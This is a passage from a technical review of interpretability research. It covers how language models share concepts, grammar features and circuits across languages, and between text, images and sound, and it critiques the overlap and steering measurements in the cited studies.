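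A separate language signal also helps explain why models sometimes switch to the wrong language mid-answer. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* attributes multilingual writing to two interacting processes, one that maintains the language and one that represents the meaning. If English is the default, models should usually switch to English when the first process fails.

The best-supported description of Haiku is that its concepts are neutral and English is its default output. The evidence doesn't rule out some English influence on the concepts themselves, especially in models like Llama 2 that were trained on very little text in other languages. Literal translation into English is the least likely of the three positions, because we would also see its main evidence if neutral concepts were strongly linked to English words.

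### Text as a possible default among modalities

If English is the default among languages, text may be the default among modalities. The same three positions are possible for text. A model could turn a photograph into words and work on those. It could work in concepts that belong to no modality but lie closest to text. Or it could work in neutral concepts and merely produce text unless someone asks for a picture or a spoken reply.

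The logit lens is even less able to settle this for images than for languages. It can rank Chinese words above English ones, but in a model that writes only text, it decodes every image token as text. A more useful test, like the "kennen" example, would use details that a short description leaves out, such as the exact shade of a leaf or the angle of a chair. If the middle layers use such details to solve a task, the model is working with more than a caption. For speech, the equivalent details would be tone of voice and accent, which a transcript omits.

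## How far grammar is shared across languages

To judge whether images behave like another language inside a model, we need to know how many features two languages share there. If French and Hindi share only some of their features, partial overlap between text and images wouldn't set images apart. Grammar is a useful test because it differs so much between languages. English, French and Chinese all have a word for "small", but Spanish verbs change with their subject, unlike Chinese verbs.

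Two languages can share grammar inside a model in several ways:

- They share a concept if the same direction stands for, say, "plural" in both.
- They share an operation if the model gets from a plural subject to a plural verb by the same steps, so that changing a step has the same effect in both.
- They share components if the same attention heads and neurons carry out those steps.

A model can have one kind of sharing without the others. For example, one head might carry the subject's number to the verb in French and another might do so in Russian, with both heads reading and writing the same "plural" direction. The languages would share the concept and the operation, but not the components. Conversely, a head might matter in two languages only because it does something general, such as passing on information about the previous word.

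### Features for gender, number and tense

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for grammatical concepts shared across languages in Llama 3 8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya 23 8B, designed for 23 languages. They used sentences in those 23 languages with every word labelled for grammar. For each language and concept, such as past tense, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the model's middle layer. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the 32 features that most influenced each classifier, and compared these lists between languages.

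The intersection over union reached 50% for some concepts, which means that two lists of 32 features had about 21 in common. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was similar in both models for most concepts, so a model doesn't seem to need balanced training data to develop shared grammar. As a rough baseline, different concepts had on average 13.9% of their multilingual features in common. Masculine and singular shared 40.6%, probably because many words mark both at once.

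Removing every feature that appeared in the lists of at least two languages cut the classifiers' average accuracy on Llama 3 to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features cut it to 64%, so that quarter accounts for most of the drop. But the researchers trained the classifiers themselves, so the results show what information the features carry, not whether the model uses it.

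Brinkmann and colleagues set a single feature to a multiple of its usual maximum while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, and it rarely affected the other two. For some concepts, though, one feature often wasn't enough. The researchers also had to tune the strength for particular concepts and languages, and some translations were nonsense.

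*Crosscoding Through Time* follows features through the training of BLOOM-1B with a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on several checkpoints at once so that the same feature can be recognised in each. The researchers picked the ten features with the most influence on subject–verb agreement for each of English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Hindi. The languages in Latin script came to share many of these features. Hindi shared few, and most of its overlap came from features for punctuation and brackets.

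An overlap count gives a bracket feature the same weight as a plural feature, so it overstates even the little grammar that Hindi shares. The most influential features for Hindi respond mainly to things like its possessive markers, verb endings and word for "not". The published list has 18 features from three checkpoints, and the 16 that the researchers could interpret all respond mainly to Hindi. None of those 16 is a punctuation feature, so the punctuation finding probably relies on features from the English and French lists that also fire on Hindi text.

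Hindi may be isolated because its verbs can agree with the object as well as the subject, because it has its own script, or because it made up only 2% of the training text, compared with 15% for French. The study can't separate these explanations, and it covers only one middle layer of a small model. But some grammar stays separate even between languages with more training data. In the models studied in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, the circuits for determiners and prepositions remained largely language-specific.

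### One language in two scripts

Serbian makes it possible to change the script and nothing else. People write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and software can convert one into the other without changing the meaning. In Gemma's tokenizer, the two versions have no tokens in common. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, took 30 sentences, a paraphrase of each and an unrelated sentence for each. For five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, Karne compared the sparse autoencoder features active at the last token. These are the averages across all sizes and layers tested:

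| Pair of sentences | Intersection over union |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, different script | 0.58 |
| Paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Paraphrase, different script | 0.47 |
| Unrelated, both Serbian, different script | 0.28 |
| Unrelated, one Serbian and one English | 0.19 |

On average, changing the script altered the features slightly less than rewording the sentence did, but not in every model. In the smallest model, the overlap was 0.50 between scripts and about 0.61 between paraphrases in the same script. In the largest, it was 0.65 between scripts and about 0.50 between paraphrases.

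The overlap between unrelated sentences in different scripts fell from about 0.42 in the smallest model to 0.21 in the largest. Corrected for chance as before, the overlap between scripts rose from 0.14 to 0.56. It rose at every step in model size, which is more consistent than the increase found in studies of separate languages. However, the result comes from only 30 sets of sentences in one language, and no intervention tested whether the shared features affect the output.

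Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, come to nearly the opposite conclusion. They converted text in languages such as Hindi and Chinese into Latin letters and looked for neurons and features associated with each version. The overlap between the original and romanised versions was typically below 0.3, and the romanised version had almost no overlap with English. The overlap was also low in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which could translate romanised text fairly well. Shuffling the words in a sentence had much less effect. In languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, the overlap between normal and shuffled text was often above 0.7.

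Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the two studies count. Karne counts every active feature, whereas Verma and colleagues count only units that respond selectively to particular languages, which leaves out features that fire in all of them. A model could represent the content of a Hindi sentence the same way in Hindi's own script and in Latin letters, and still have separate signals for Hindi in each script. Serbian is also an unusually favorable case because both of its scripts are in everyday use, so the models were probably trained on plenty of text in each, whereas automatically romanised Chinese must be much rarer.

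### Verb agreement in 29 languages

Besides comparing model sizes, as described earlier, Gidi and colleagues made the broadest comparison of components, covering 29 languages in six models from five families (BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen). They gave each model a verb and a pronoun and asked for the matching present-tense form. For the Spanish verb "comer" (to eat), the right answer is "como" after "yo" (I) and "comes" after "tú" (you). They kept only verbs whose two forms differ in just the last token, and only prompts that the model answered correctly.

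To score a head's effect when its output is copied from, say, the "yo" run into the "tú" run, they calculated

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_tú) / (Δ_yo − Δ_tú)

where Δ is the score of the "yo" ending minus the score of the "tú" ending. A head with a recovery of 0 has no effect on the choice, and a head with a recovery of 1 switches it completely. As in the size comparison, the researchers correlated the languages' maps of these scores, ignoring whether each head pushed towards or against the right ending.

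Among languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation was 0.59. The average ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on which forms the researchers contrasted, and correlations varied a lot between pairs of languages (standard deviation 0.32). The similarity extended beyond a few closely related languages.

Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish use the same verb form for every subject in these tests, so there is no second form to compare. To include them, the researchers measured how much each head raises the score of the correct form alone. On this measure, pairs of languages that both mark agreement were much more similar than pairs in which only one does. English is in between because it changes the verb only in the third person singular. In all six models, English was more similar to the languages with agreement in cases like "he speaks" than in cases where the verb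 stays the same. Gidi and colleagues conclude that sharing depends mainly on whether the languages require the same grammatical operation.

The English result is persuasive because it holds the language constant, but noise may explain part of the difference. When the verb has only one form, changing the subject hardly affects the right answer, so each head's measured effect is probably small, and maps of small effects tend to correlate poorly. That would also explain why the maps for the four languages without agreement were not very similar to one another.

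The researchers also checked whether the shared heads play the same role in different languages. They took heads that were among the 20 most important in both languages of a pair and measured how much attention each gives to the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. These attention profiles had an average similarity of about 0.93 between languages. The important heads gave about 29% of their attention to the pronoun in languages with agreement, compared with 18% in languages without agreement.

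The 0.93 figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the attention in every language goes to "everything else", which makes any two profiles look alike. Even the average profiles of languages with and without agreement would score about 0.98 on cosine similarity, a common measure that is 1 for identical proportions. A comparison with randomly chosen heads would have been useful. Attention also shows only which words a head attends to, not what information it passes on. The study is therefore good evidence that agreement relies on the same heads in many languages, and weaker evidence that those heads do the same thing in each language.

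### Using one language's grammar in another

Moving a grammatical signal between languages tests more directly whether they share an operation. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* describes such a test in 15 languages and four small models. Suppose b is a model's state for a sentence beginning "The man near the cabinet", and s is its state for "The men near the cabinet". The researchers trained a direction a, of length 1, so that the change

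b → b + ((s − b) · a) a

makes the model continue with "are" instead of "is". The change replaces the part of b that lies along a with the corresponding part of s and leaves the rest alone. They then applied a direction learned in one language to sentences in another. If an Italian direction switches a Bulgarian verb from singular to plural, the later layers must be reading number from the same direction in both languages.

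The directions transferred between languages for number agreement, for pronouns that match a person's gender, and for sentences such as "I know what she saw", in which the object comes early. The effects were clearly larger than in control tests, which applied a direction to a different construction or called for unrelated words. Transfer also worked between languages with different scripts. The more two languages differed in syntax, the weaker the transfer was, and language family alone didn't explain the pattern well.

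These results are the best evidence here for a partly shared operation, though the test doesn't identify all the steps or show which heads and neurons carry them out. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examines the signals that components carry in another task, tracking who gives something to whom. In English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, models used shared mechanisms that also carried language-specific signals. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, though the study has only six language pairs. The toxicity features in Qwen3 likewise overlapped less between distant languages.

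### Which figures can be compared with figures for images

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, found that circuits for the same task on text and on images share an average of 18% of their components. This is much lower than the 0.59 for agreement or the 50% for grammatical features, but it was measured differently. The 18% is based on individual heads and neurons, mostly compared at matching positions in the prompt, and is corrected for the overlap between random circuits of the same sizes. None of the figures for languages was measured in all of these ways.

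| Figure for languages | What it measures | Comparable with 18%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59, from Gidi and colleagues | Correlation between maps of attention heads | No, because it isn't a share of components and leaves out neurons |
| Overlap of the top 20 heads, also from Gidi and colleagues | Intersection over union of heads | Roughly, if the image figure is also limited to heads |
| Up to 50%, from Brinkmann and colleagues | Intersection over union of influential features in one layer | No, because different components can produce the same feature |
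| 0.58, from Karne | Intersection over union of all features active at one token | No, because it covers features that may have nothing to do with a task |

In an invented example, a model has 1,000 heads, of which 20 matter equally in each language and the rest don't matter at all. If the two languages share 12 of these heads, their maps have a correlation of 0.59, but the intersection over union is only 12/28, or 0.43. The overlap could be far smaller at the same correlation if a few shared heads had much larger effects than the others.

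Feature overlaps can be compared only with other feature overlaps, ideally from the same dictionary and layer. Transfer experiments are easier to extend to images, since researchers could learn a direction for "plural" from text and test it on a picture of several objects. They would still have to compare the effect with the effect of transferring a direction between two languages in the same model.

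A perfect overlap of 1 is an unrealistic benchmark for comparing circuits, because circuits differ even when the task is the same. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of a single task and finds that they share, on average, between 0.30 and 0.66 of their most important links.

Circuits for unrelated tasks can also overlap a great deal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 between circuits for different tasks in Gemma 2 models, using one common method. Much of this overlap may come from general-purpose components. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) describes a network that is part of every circuit studied, and removing it shrinks the circuits to half their size or less. The circuits for two languages could therefore overlap heavily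 without sharing anything specific to grammar.

Correcting for random circuits doesn't solve this problem, because a random selection of components would rarely include the whole general-purpose network. Some of the 18% for text and images may therefore also come from that network. A fairer baseline would be the overlap between circuits for different tasks in the same model, and a fairer ceiling would be the overlap between circuits for the same task in two languages.

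## The same test applied to languages, images and sound

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran the same test on translated sentences, captioned photographs and labelled recordings. They then tried to change models' answers about pictures and sounds by inserting English words.

### The hub and its two tests

The name comes from a neuroscience theory that separate brain areas handle sight, hearing and the other senses, and all connect to a "hub" that stores what things mean. Wu and colleagues propose that language models learn a similar arrangement, and that the three-stage account holds for every kind of input. A model could instead keep a separate region of its internal space for each kind of input.

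The first test compares matching pairs with mismatched ones. Let h(x) be the model's state at some layer after reading x. Suppose x is a photograph of a dog on a beach, y is its caption, and u is the caption of an unrelated photograph. The hypothesis predicts that

similarity(h(x), h(y)) > similarity(h(x), h(u))

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two states. In practice, the researchers subtract the average for mismatched pairs from the average for matching ones, separately for each layer, and look for a result above zero. A raw cosine would be hard to interpret in a space with thousands of dimensions.

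The second test applies to models with a dominant language. A middle-layer state should be closer to the next word in that language than to its equivalent in the input language. For example, if an English-dominant model is given the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to", its state should be closer to "write" than to the Chinese equivalent. Wu and colleagues measure this with the logit lens. A model whose shared space isn't close to any one language's words could pass the first test but fail this one.

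### Translations, captions and sound labels

The researchers tested languages using news sentences with professional translations. They added "This represents", or its Chinese equivalent, to the end of each sentence because models tend to switch back to their dominant language after a complete sentence. They tested images using LLaVA, which connects an image encoder to a language model, and Chameleon, which turns images into discrete tokens. They tested sound using SALMONN, an audio-language model, and ten-second clips with labels such as "duck quacking".

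| Inputs | Models | Are matching pairs closer? | Are middle layers nearest to the dominant language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,260 English–Chinese sentence pairs | Llama 2, Llama 3, Baichuan 2, BLOOM | Yes, most clearly in the middle layers | English in the Llama models, Chinese in Baichuan 2, no clear language in BLOOM |
| 1,000 images and captions | LLaVA 7B, Chameleon 7B | Yes | No equivalent test |
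| 1,000 sounds and labels | SALMONN | Yes, in the middle layers | No equivalent test |

Baichuan 2 was trained mostly on Chinese text, and its middle layers were closer to Chinese words even when the input was English. BLOOM, whose training data is more balanced across languages, passed the first test, but its middle layers weren't closer to either language. The tokens closest to its middle-layer states were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. A common space therefore doesn't need a dominant language, which agrees with the results from small models trained without English. The second test relies on the logit lens, so a model whose neutral concepts lie close to English words would also pass it.

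The second test has no direct equivalent for images and sound, because a photograph has no "next image word" to compare with the English one. The researchers instead used the logit lens to check whether parts of the input resembled suitable English words. They gave LLaVA images in a single colour (red, green, blue or black). In some middle layers, the colour's name was the closest word in the whole vocabulary for slightly more than 20% of the patches. That is far above chance for a vocabulary of thousands of words, but most patches were closest to something else, even though the image contained only that colour.

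On ordinary photographs, patches in both LLaVA and Chameleon matched the nouns in the right caption better than those in an unrelated one. LLaVA's patches also matched the label of the object they showed much better than a random label. Chameleon's did so in only one middle layer, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. For SALMONN, the words of the correct label scored higher than those of another label.

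### Sums, code and sentence structure

Wu and colleagues also tested kinds of text that aren't ordinary language. The Llama models' states for "5+3" resembled those for "five plus three", which is unsurprising because the models probably represent "5" and "five" similarly from the start. But the state for a sum was also closer to that for a differently worded sum with the same value, such as "two plus six" for "5+3", than to those for sums with other values.

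In Python code, the model's states after a comma in a list were close to the English word "and" before the model selected the next item. Just before the model wrote a function argument, its state was closer to the argument's name, such as "start", than to the value it then wrote.

The strictest version of the first test uses sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" and a formal notation that lists who sold what to whom. Swapping the two names in the notation changes the meaning but keeps the same words, so shared words can't explain a preference for the correct version. The models' states for the sentence were still more similar to those for the correct notation than to those for the swapped one, except in BLOOM, which did little better than chance. In the tests on images and sounds, the mismatched captions or labels come only from different items.

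### Steering with English words

Wu and colleagues tested whether the models use the shared space by altering their processing of other inputs with English words. For Spanish and Chinese, they steered Llama much as Schut and colleagues did. They subtracted its state for "Bad" from its state for "Good", multiplied the difference by five and added the result at a middle layer. To make the text more negative, they reversed the direction. They did this for 1,000 text openings in each language and had an automatic classifier rate the continuations. English words worked about as well as words in the text's own language, and the continuations lost little fluency or relevance.

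In one case, with Llama 2, the English pair lowered the average sentiment score of Spanish text from 0.144 to 0.097, while the Spanish pair, "Bueno" and "Malo", lowered it only to 0.143. This fits Schut and colleagues' finding that steering vectors made from English text generally worked best.

With sums, the effect went beyond a single word. A model completing "4=1+" would normally write "3". After the researchers shifted its state from "three" towards "two", it wrote "2" and then added "+1" to make the sum correct. At the most effective shift strength, this worked in over 90% of cases. In code, intervening with the words "start" and "end" changed up to 67% of calls such as "range(5)" into the equivalent "range(0, 5)".

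The image experiment used Chameleon and pictures containing two colours. From a chosen layer onwards, the researchers replaced the states of all the patches in one colour with a vector made by subtracting the output vector for the old colour's English name from the one for a new colour's name. They then asked Chameleon which two colours the image contained. If a picture was red and green and they replaced red with blue, the correct answer was blue and green.

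The second colour is a control. Inserting "blue" might make the model more likely to say "blue" whatever it was describing, in which case it would probably get the unchanged colour wrong. The researchers counted a case as a success only if the model named both the new colour and the unchanged one. At the best layer, it did so in over 80% of the 48 cases.

For sound, they played SALMONN 1,000 animal noises and asked whether each animal was a mammal. They added a vector for another animal's name and subtracted the one for the real animal. With a dog's bark, for example, they might add "frog" and subtract "dog". The stronger the change, the more the answers moved towards "no" for mammal noises and towards "yes" for the others. Since the answers were "yes" or "no", the model couldn't have produced this shift just by repeating the inserted name.

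These experiments show that the models can use English word vectors placed among image or audio tokens. They are weaker evidence that the models normally represent pictures and sounds that way. In the colour experiment, the inserted vector replaced the original state of the patches, so the model had only that vector to use and might have processed it as a word in an unusual place. Wu and colleagues point out that, unlike a normal word, the vector is repeated for every patch and held constant through the layers. The model may still process it as a word despite these differences.

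The animal experiment is better in this respect because it leaves the rest of the model's state for the recording in place. But the inserted "frog" could still have produced the answer on its own. A more direct test would subtract the direction for "dog" from the model's state for a bark and add nothing. If the model represents the sound of a dog partly along that direction, it should become worse at recognising the animal. Subtracting the direction for an unrelated word at the same strength should have a smaller effect.

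### From similar states to shared features

A difference above zero can be statistically clear but very small. If matching captions had an average similarity of 0.42 and mismatched ones 0.40, a thousand pairs might be enough to detect the difference, but nearly all of the similarity would be unrelated to the particular image. The difference could also come from the general topic, since even a crude representation of "kitchen" would place a photograph of a kitchen closer to its caption than to one about a giraffe. A stricter test would use captions such as "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog", like the swapped names in the formal notation.

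Subtracting the baseline should remove most of the similarity that Wang and colleagues found even for random noise, because that similarity should affect matching and mismatched pairs about equally.

Wang and colleagues' other results suggest that little might remain. Besides noise, they tested real images unrelated to the question. One standard score measures how closely the best-matched directions of the image tokens and the text tokens agree. Across the 13 models, its median was 0.705 for the right image and 0.664 for an unrelated one, so only about 6% of the score depended on having the right image. On another standard measure, the medians were 0.100 and 0.098. These scores compare images with questions instead of captions and aren't on the same scale as Wu and colleagues' cosines, but those cosines could also be nearly as high for unrelated images.

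The natural way to judge how far an image behaves like another language is to compare it with a translation in the same model. A rough measure would be how much matching captions gain over their baseline relative to how much translations gain over theirs, for example half as much. Wu and colleagues tested translations and images in different models, so their results don't allow this comparison.

Even a large difference wouldn't prove that text and images share features. Suppose a model has one feature for pictures of dogs and another for the word "dog", with a cosine of 0.1 between them, and each is perpendicular to every other feature. The picture would then have a similarity of 0.1 with "dog" and 0 with "cat", so the model would pass the first test even though it has separate features for the picture and the word.

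Something like this seems to happen in models trained to give pictures and their captions similar vectors. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to such models and found that most features respond mainly to images or mainly to text. The models can still match a picture with its caption because related features are linked.

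These models don't generate text, so it is more relevant to test a language model that takes in images. In an exploratory analysis of LLaVA 1.5, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the most active 1% of features for images and for text about the same kind of object. For most of the objects examined, the images and text shared some of these features.

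In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) found less sharing in LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a later model in the same series. They trained sparse autoencoders on text and image tokens in five layers. Human raters compared the text and images that most strongly activated a feature, and counted the feature as multimodal if the two had the same meaning. Text and image features were largely separate, though the share of multimodal features grew in deeper layers.

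Rajaram and colleagues' interventions also limit how far Wu and colleagues' results generalise. They first made steering vectors from images by subtracting the average state for one kind of object from the average for another. Adding such a vector to the image tokens changed what the model described. For example, when they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. They then made vectors from text, some from the words' output vectors and others from the model's internal states for the words. Neither kind worked better than random vectors.

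They suggest timing as an explanation. Deleting the image tokens' states in early layers ruined the description, but deleting them after layer 12 made almost no difference, because the model had already moved the information to the text tokens. The image tokens come to resemble text mainly in later layers, when the model no longer uses them, so a rise in similarity there might not affect the answer.

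This doesn't contradict the colour experiment, because the models are different, four plain colours are much simpler than hay bales and pizza, and replacing a state is more drastic than adding to it. But Rajaram and colleagues came closer to testing whether a picture's own features match those for text, and the text vectors failed. Wu and colleagues' results for images are good evidence that some content lies near related words, but only suggestive evidence of shared features.

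LLaVA, Chameleon and SALMONN are also old models. Chameleon couldn't reliably recognise colours beyond the four tested, or answer questions about where the colours were in a picture. Newer models that learn from images throughout their training could share more features between text and images, or could have room for better image-specific ones.

### Do separate models become more alike as they grow?

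Much of the evidence on size comes from comparing a language model with a separately trained vision model. These comparisons go back to "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024), which used 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The paper listed each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. The score is the fraction of neighbours the two lists share, and it was higher for better language models.

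Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated this with far more data. For one pair of models, the score was 0.135 on the original collection, a little more than one neighbour in ten. It fell to 0.008 when the neighbours could come from 15 million items. A larger collection makes the test stricter because it contains much closer matches for each model. The vision model's nearest match might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. But two language models or two vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the strictness of the test can't explain the whole drop.

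The score stayed stable when the researchers lengthened the lists to 1% of the collection. Vision and language models therefore seem to group items into the same broad categories, but to differ in which items within a category they represent as most alike.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether the trend with model quality continued. Among recent models, higher scores on reasoning and knowledge tests no longer went with a closer match to vision models. The trend partly continued for scores on two older language benchmarks. They found essentially no trend for sound, perhaps because the captions were so short.

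A different measure gives a more favorable picture, at least at first. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, find each item's nearest neighbour in model X and look up its rank among that item's neighbours in model Y. With N items, they calculate

Δ(X → Y) = 2 × (average rank) / (N − 1)

A value near 0 means that X predicts Y's neighbours well, and a value of 1 means that it doesn't help predict them. Representations of captions in DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, were compared with representations of photographs in three sizes of DINOv2, a vision model trained without text. The score was 0.15 for the small version of DINOv2 and 0.10 for both the base and large versions, so prediction improved from small to base but not from base to large.

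How a vision model learns appears to matter more than its size. The largest one tested, with 1.4 billion parameters, learned to predict images piece by piece and had the worst score, 0.40. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) reports that increasing size alone, from 300 million to 2 billion parameters, had little effect on how well vision models connected images with text. A 7-billion-parameter model did better, but it had also learned from more data.

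Acevedo and colleagues got more encouraging results for languages when they compared English and Italian sentences inside the same model. They tested Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, as well as DeepSeek-V3. In larger models, a sentence's neighbours were a better predictor of its translation's neighbours, mainly in the inner layers. This adds to the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku that sharing between languages can grow with model size, although the study measured how sentences are arranged, not which features they share.

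Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, argue that neighbours are the wrong thing to compare. They ask whether going from "cat" to "dog" means moving in the same direction in two models. If a and b are the two models' states for items i and j, they calculate

cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ)

after rotating one model's space to match the other as well as possible. They did this for 25 vision models and 19 language models, using both individual examples and averages for whole concepts:

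| Models compared | Individual examples | Whole concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Two vision models | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| A vision model and a language model | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Untrained networks scored close to zero, so the agreement between vision and language models is real, but it is much weaker than the agreement between two language models. Shang and colleagues report that similarity increases with model size, but it didn't in one comparison across modalities. Llama 3 8B scored 0.311 with the large version of CLIP, a vision model trained on captioned images, and 0.306 with the huge version. Shang and colleagues didn't test the largest current models.

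The prompt can also affect the result. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025), larger text-only models became more similar to vision and audio models when the prompt asked them to imagine seeing or hearing something. But the larger models also had more distinct internal states for the "see" and "hear" prompts.

Even a steady rise in similarity between separate models needn't carry over to a single model. Shang and colleagues rotate one space onto the other before comparing them. If a multimodal model kept a complete copy of its text concepts for images, pointing in different directions, the copies would match perfectly after a rotation even though the model had no features in common between text and images.

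### Does sharing grow inside a single multimodal model?

There is much less evidence about this, and some of it concerns only the models' answers. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaces words in questions with pictures of the same things. Every model tested became less accurate, with a gap of 4.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, and up to 47.4% for InternVL2-8B. The gap tended to grow as pictures replaced more of the words. A model that handled pictures exactly like words would have no gap, but a gap could also arise because the model failed to recognise a picture. The two models differ in much more than size, so comparing them can't show the effect of size.

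Wang and colleagues' models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Adding an irrelevant image lowered accuracy by a median of 2.9 percentage points in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and by 5.4 points in larger ones. Larger models seem to make more use of image content, even when doing so lowers their accuracy. They could do this through features shared with text or through separate ones.

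*Bridging the Modality Gap in KV-Cache Communication via Visually Conditioned Planning* (2026) has the most direct comparison of model sizes. It examines the keys and values that attention stores for each token in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Keys help determine which tokens the model attends to, and values contain the information it takes from them. At both sizes, image tokens remained clearly separate from text tokens.

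This result counts against text and images merging rapidly as models grow, but it covers only one doubling in size. It also comes from two-dimensional maps of a space with many more dimensions, which don't reliably show distances between groups. Even if the separation is real, a model could still pass the first test of the semantic hub hypothesis, because each picture could lie slightly closer to its own caption than to other captions while all the pictures lay far from all the text. Running that test on translations and captioned images in several sizes of the same model would show whether the gain for images catches up with the gain for languages.

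## Images: shared functions, mostly separate parts

A picture and its caption can produce similar states even if the model processes them with different attention heads and neurons. Vision-language models often answer correctly when information comes as text but incorrectly when the same information comes as a picture. To find out where the processing differs, Nikankin and colleagues traced and compared the circuits that models use for text and image versions of the same tasks.

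### Five tasks in two versions

| Task | Text version | Image version |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | A list such as "book tree book cup" | A generated picture of the objects |
| Arithmetic | A typed calculation | The calculation in black on a white background |
| Spatial ordering | A description of four coloured objects in a row | A rendered scene with four coloured objects |
| Factual recall | The name of a person or landmark | A photograph of the person or landmark |
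| Sentiment | A short description of a happy, sad or neutral scene | A generated picture of the scene |

Every prompt consists of the data (a text or an image), a question about the data, and a last token, where the model produces its answer. The question is nearly the same for texts and images. For factual recall, the researchers removed photographs that revealed the answer, such as one of a basketball player holding a basketball.

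The researchers tested Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B, which all connect an image encoder to a language model. Qwen2-VL's language model was first trained on text alone, while Gemma's was trained on both text and images from the start. The models were usually more accurate on text. For example, when asked for the colour of an object in a given position, Gemma was correct 76% of the time from a description and 46% from a picture. Pixtral, however, counted more accurately from pictures (66%) than from text (49%).

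### Finding and comparing the circuits

A component here is one attention head or one MLP neuron at one position in the prompt. Activation patching from a prompt with a different answer would show how much it changes D, the score of the right answer minus the score of the other prompt's answer. These models have far too many components to test one by one, so Nikankin and colleagues estimated each effect as

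effect ≈ |(a′ − a) × slope|

where a and a′ are the component's activity on the two prompts. The slope is the rate at which D changes with that activity, averaged over five points between the prompts.

They ranked the components by this estimate and tested groups of different sizes from the top of the list. On prompts held back for this purpose, they left the group intact and replaced the activity of everything else. They then calculated

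faithfulness = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

where D_full is the value in the intact model and D_none the value with every component replaced. The smallest group with a faithfulness above 80% became the circuit. On average, the circuits contained 7% of the model's components for text and 15% for images, partly because an image has more tokens.

The overlap scores are intersections over union, corrected for chance. They give heads and neurons equal weight, although a model has far more neurons.

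| Part of the prompt | Overlap between text and image circuits | Can the two sets of components replace each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Close to 0 | No, they do no better than random components |
| Question | 12% | Largely yes |
| Last token | 38% | Largely yes |

No single word corresponds to a single patch of an image, so at the data positions the researchers compared which heads and neurons matter, regardless of position. They still found almost no overlap. The 12% overlap for the question is more surprising, because the words are practically identical in both versions. The components that matter for those words depend heavily on whether a picture or a text came before them.

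The average of 18% probably somewhat understates how much the circuits overlap. The correction treats 100% as the highest possible overlap, but a circuit with 7% of the components and one with 15% can overlap by at most 7/15, or 47%. The circuits' sizes may differ less at the question and the last token than they do overall, so it's hard to know how much this assumption lowers the figures there.

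### Why different parts can do the same job

The last column of the table comes from a swap experiment. For a text prompt, the researchers kept the text circuit's components at the data positions and the last token, but used the image circuit's components at the question. They replaced the activity of all other components, as before, and measured faithfulness. They also ran the reverse swap, with text components in the image circuit. A score of 0 means the borrowed components did no better than a random set of the same size, and a score of 1 means they did as well as the original ones.

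This swap changes only which components the model can use, whereas the antonym experiments moved activity from one input to another. It shows that the question components for images can work with what the text components produce at the data positions, and that the text components at the last token can use the results. In that sense, the two circuits perform the same function with different components.

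Text and image circuits can do the same job with few components in common if the model has more suitable components than it needs. Suppose six heads can each carry the word "banana" from the question to the last token, and any three are enough. Small differences in strength could rank heads 1–3 highest for text and heads 4–6 highest for images. The two circuits would then share no heads, even though either set would work for both kinds of prompt. Nikankin and colleagues call this a form of redundancy.

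If that is the explanation, the low overlap partly reflects the search for the smallest sufficient circuit. The model needn't use separate components for images and text, since the unlisted heads may also be working in both cases. Removing only the text circuit's question components would help test this. If the model still answered text questions well, the other components would be acting as backups.

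The failure at the data positions is easier to interpret. An encoder design almost guarantees some difference there, but this result covers the data tokens at every layer, not just the first few. In the French antonym prompt, features shared with English were already active at the word "petit". Nikankin and colleagues found no such overlap at the image tokens. Their result concerns components, though, and two different neurons can contribute to the same feature. The language studies described above didn't swap components this way, so we don't know how well English components would process French words.

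### Feeding late image states back into early layers

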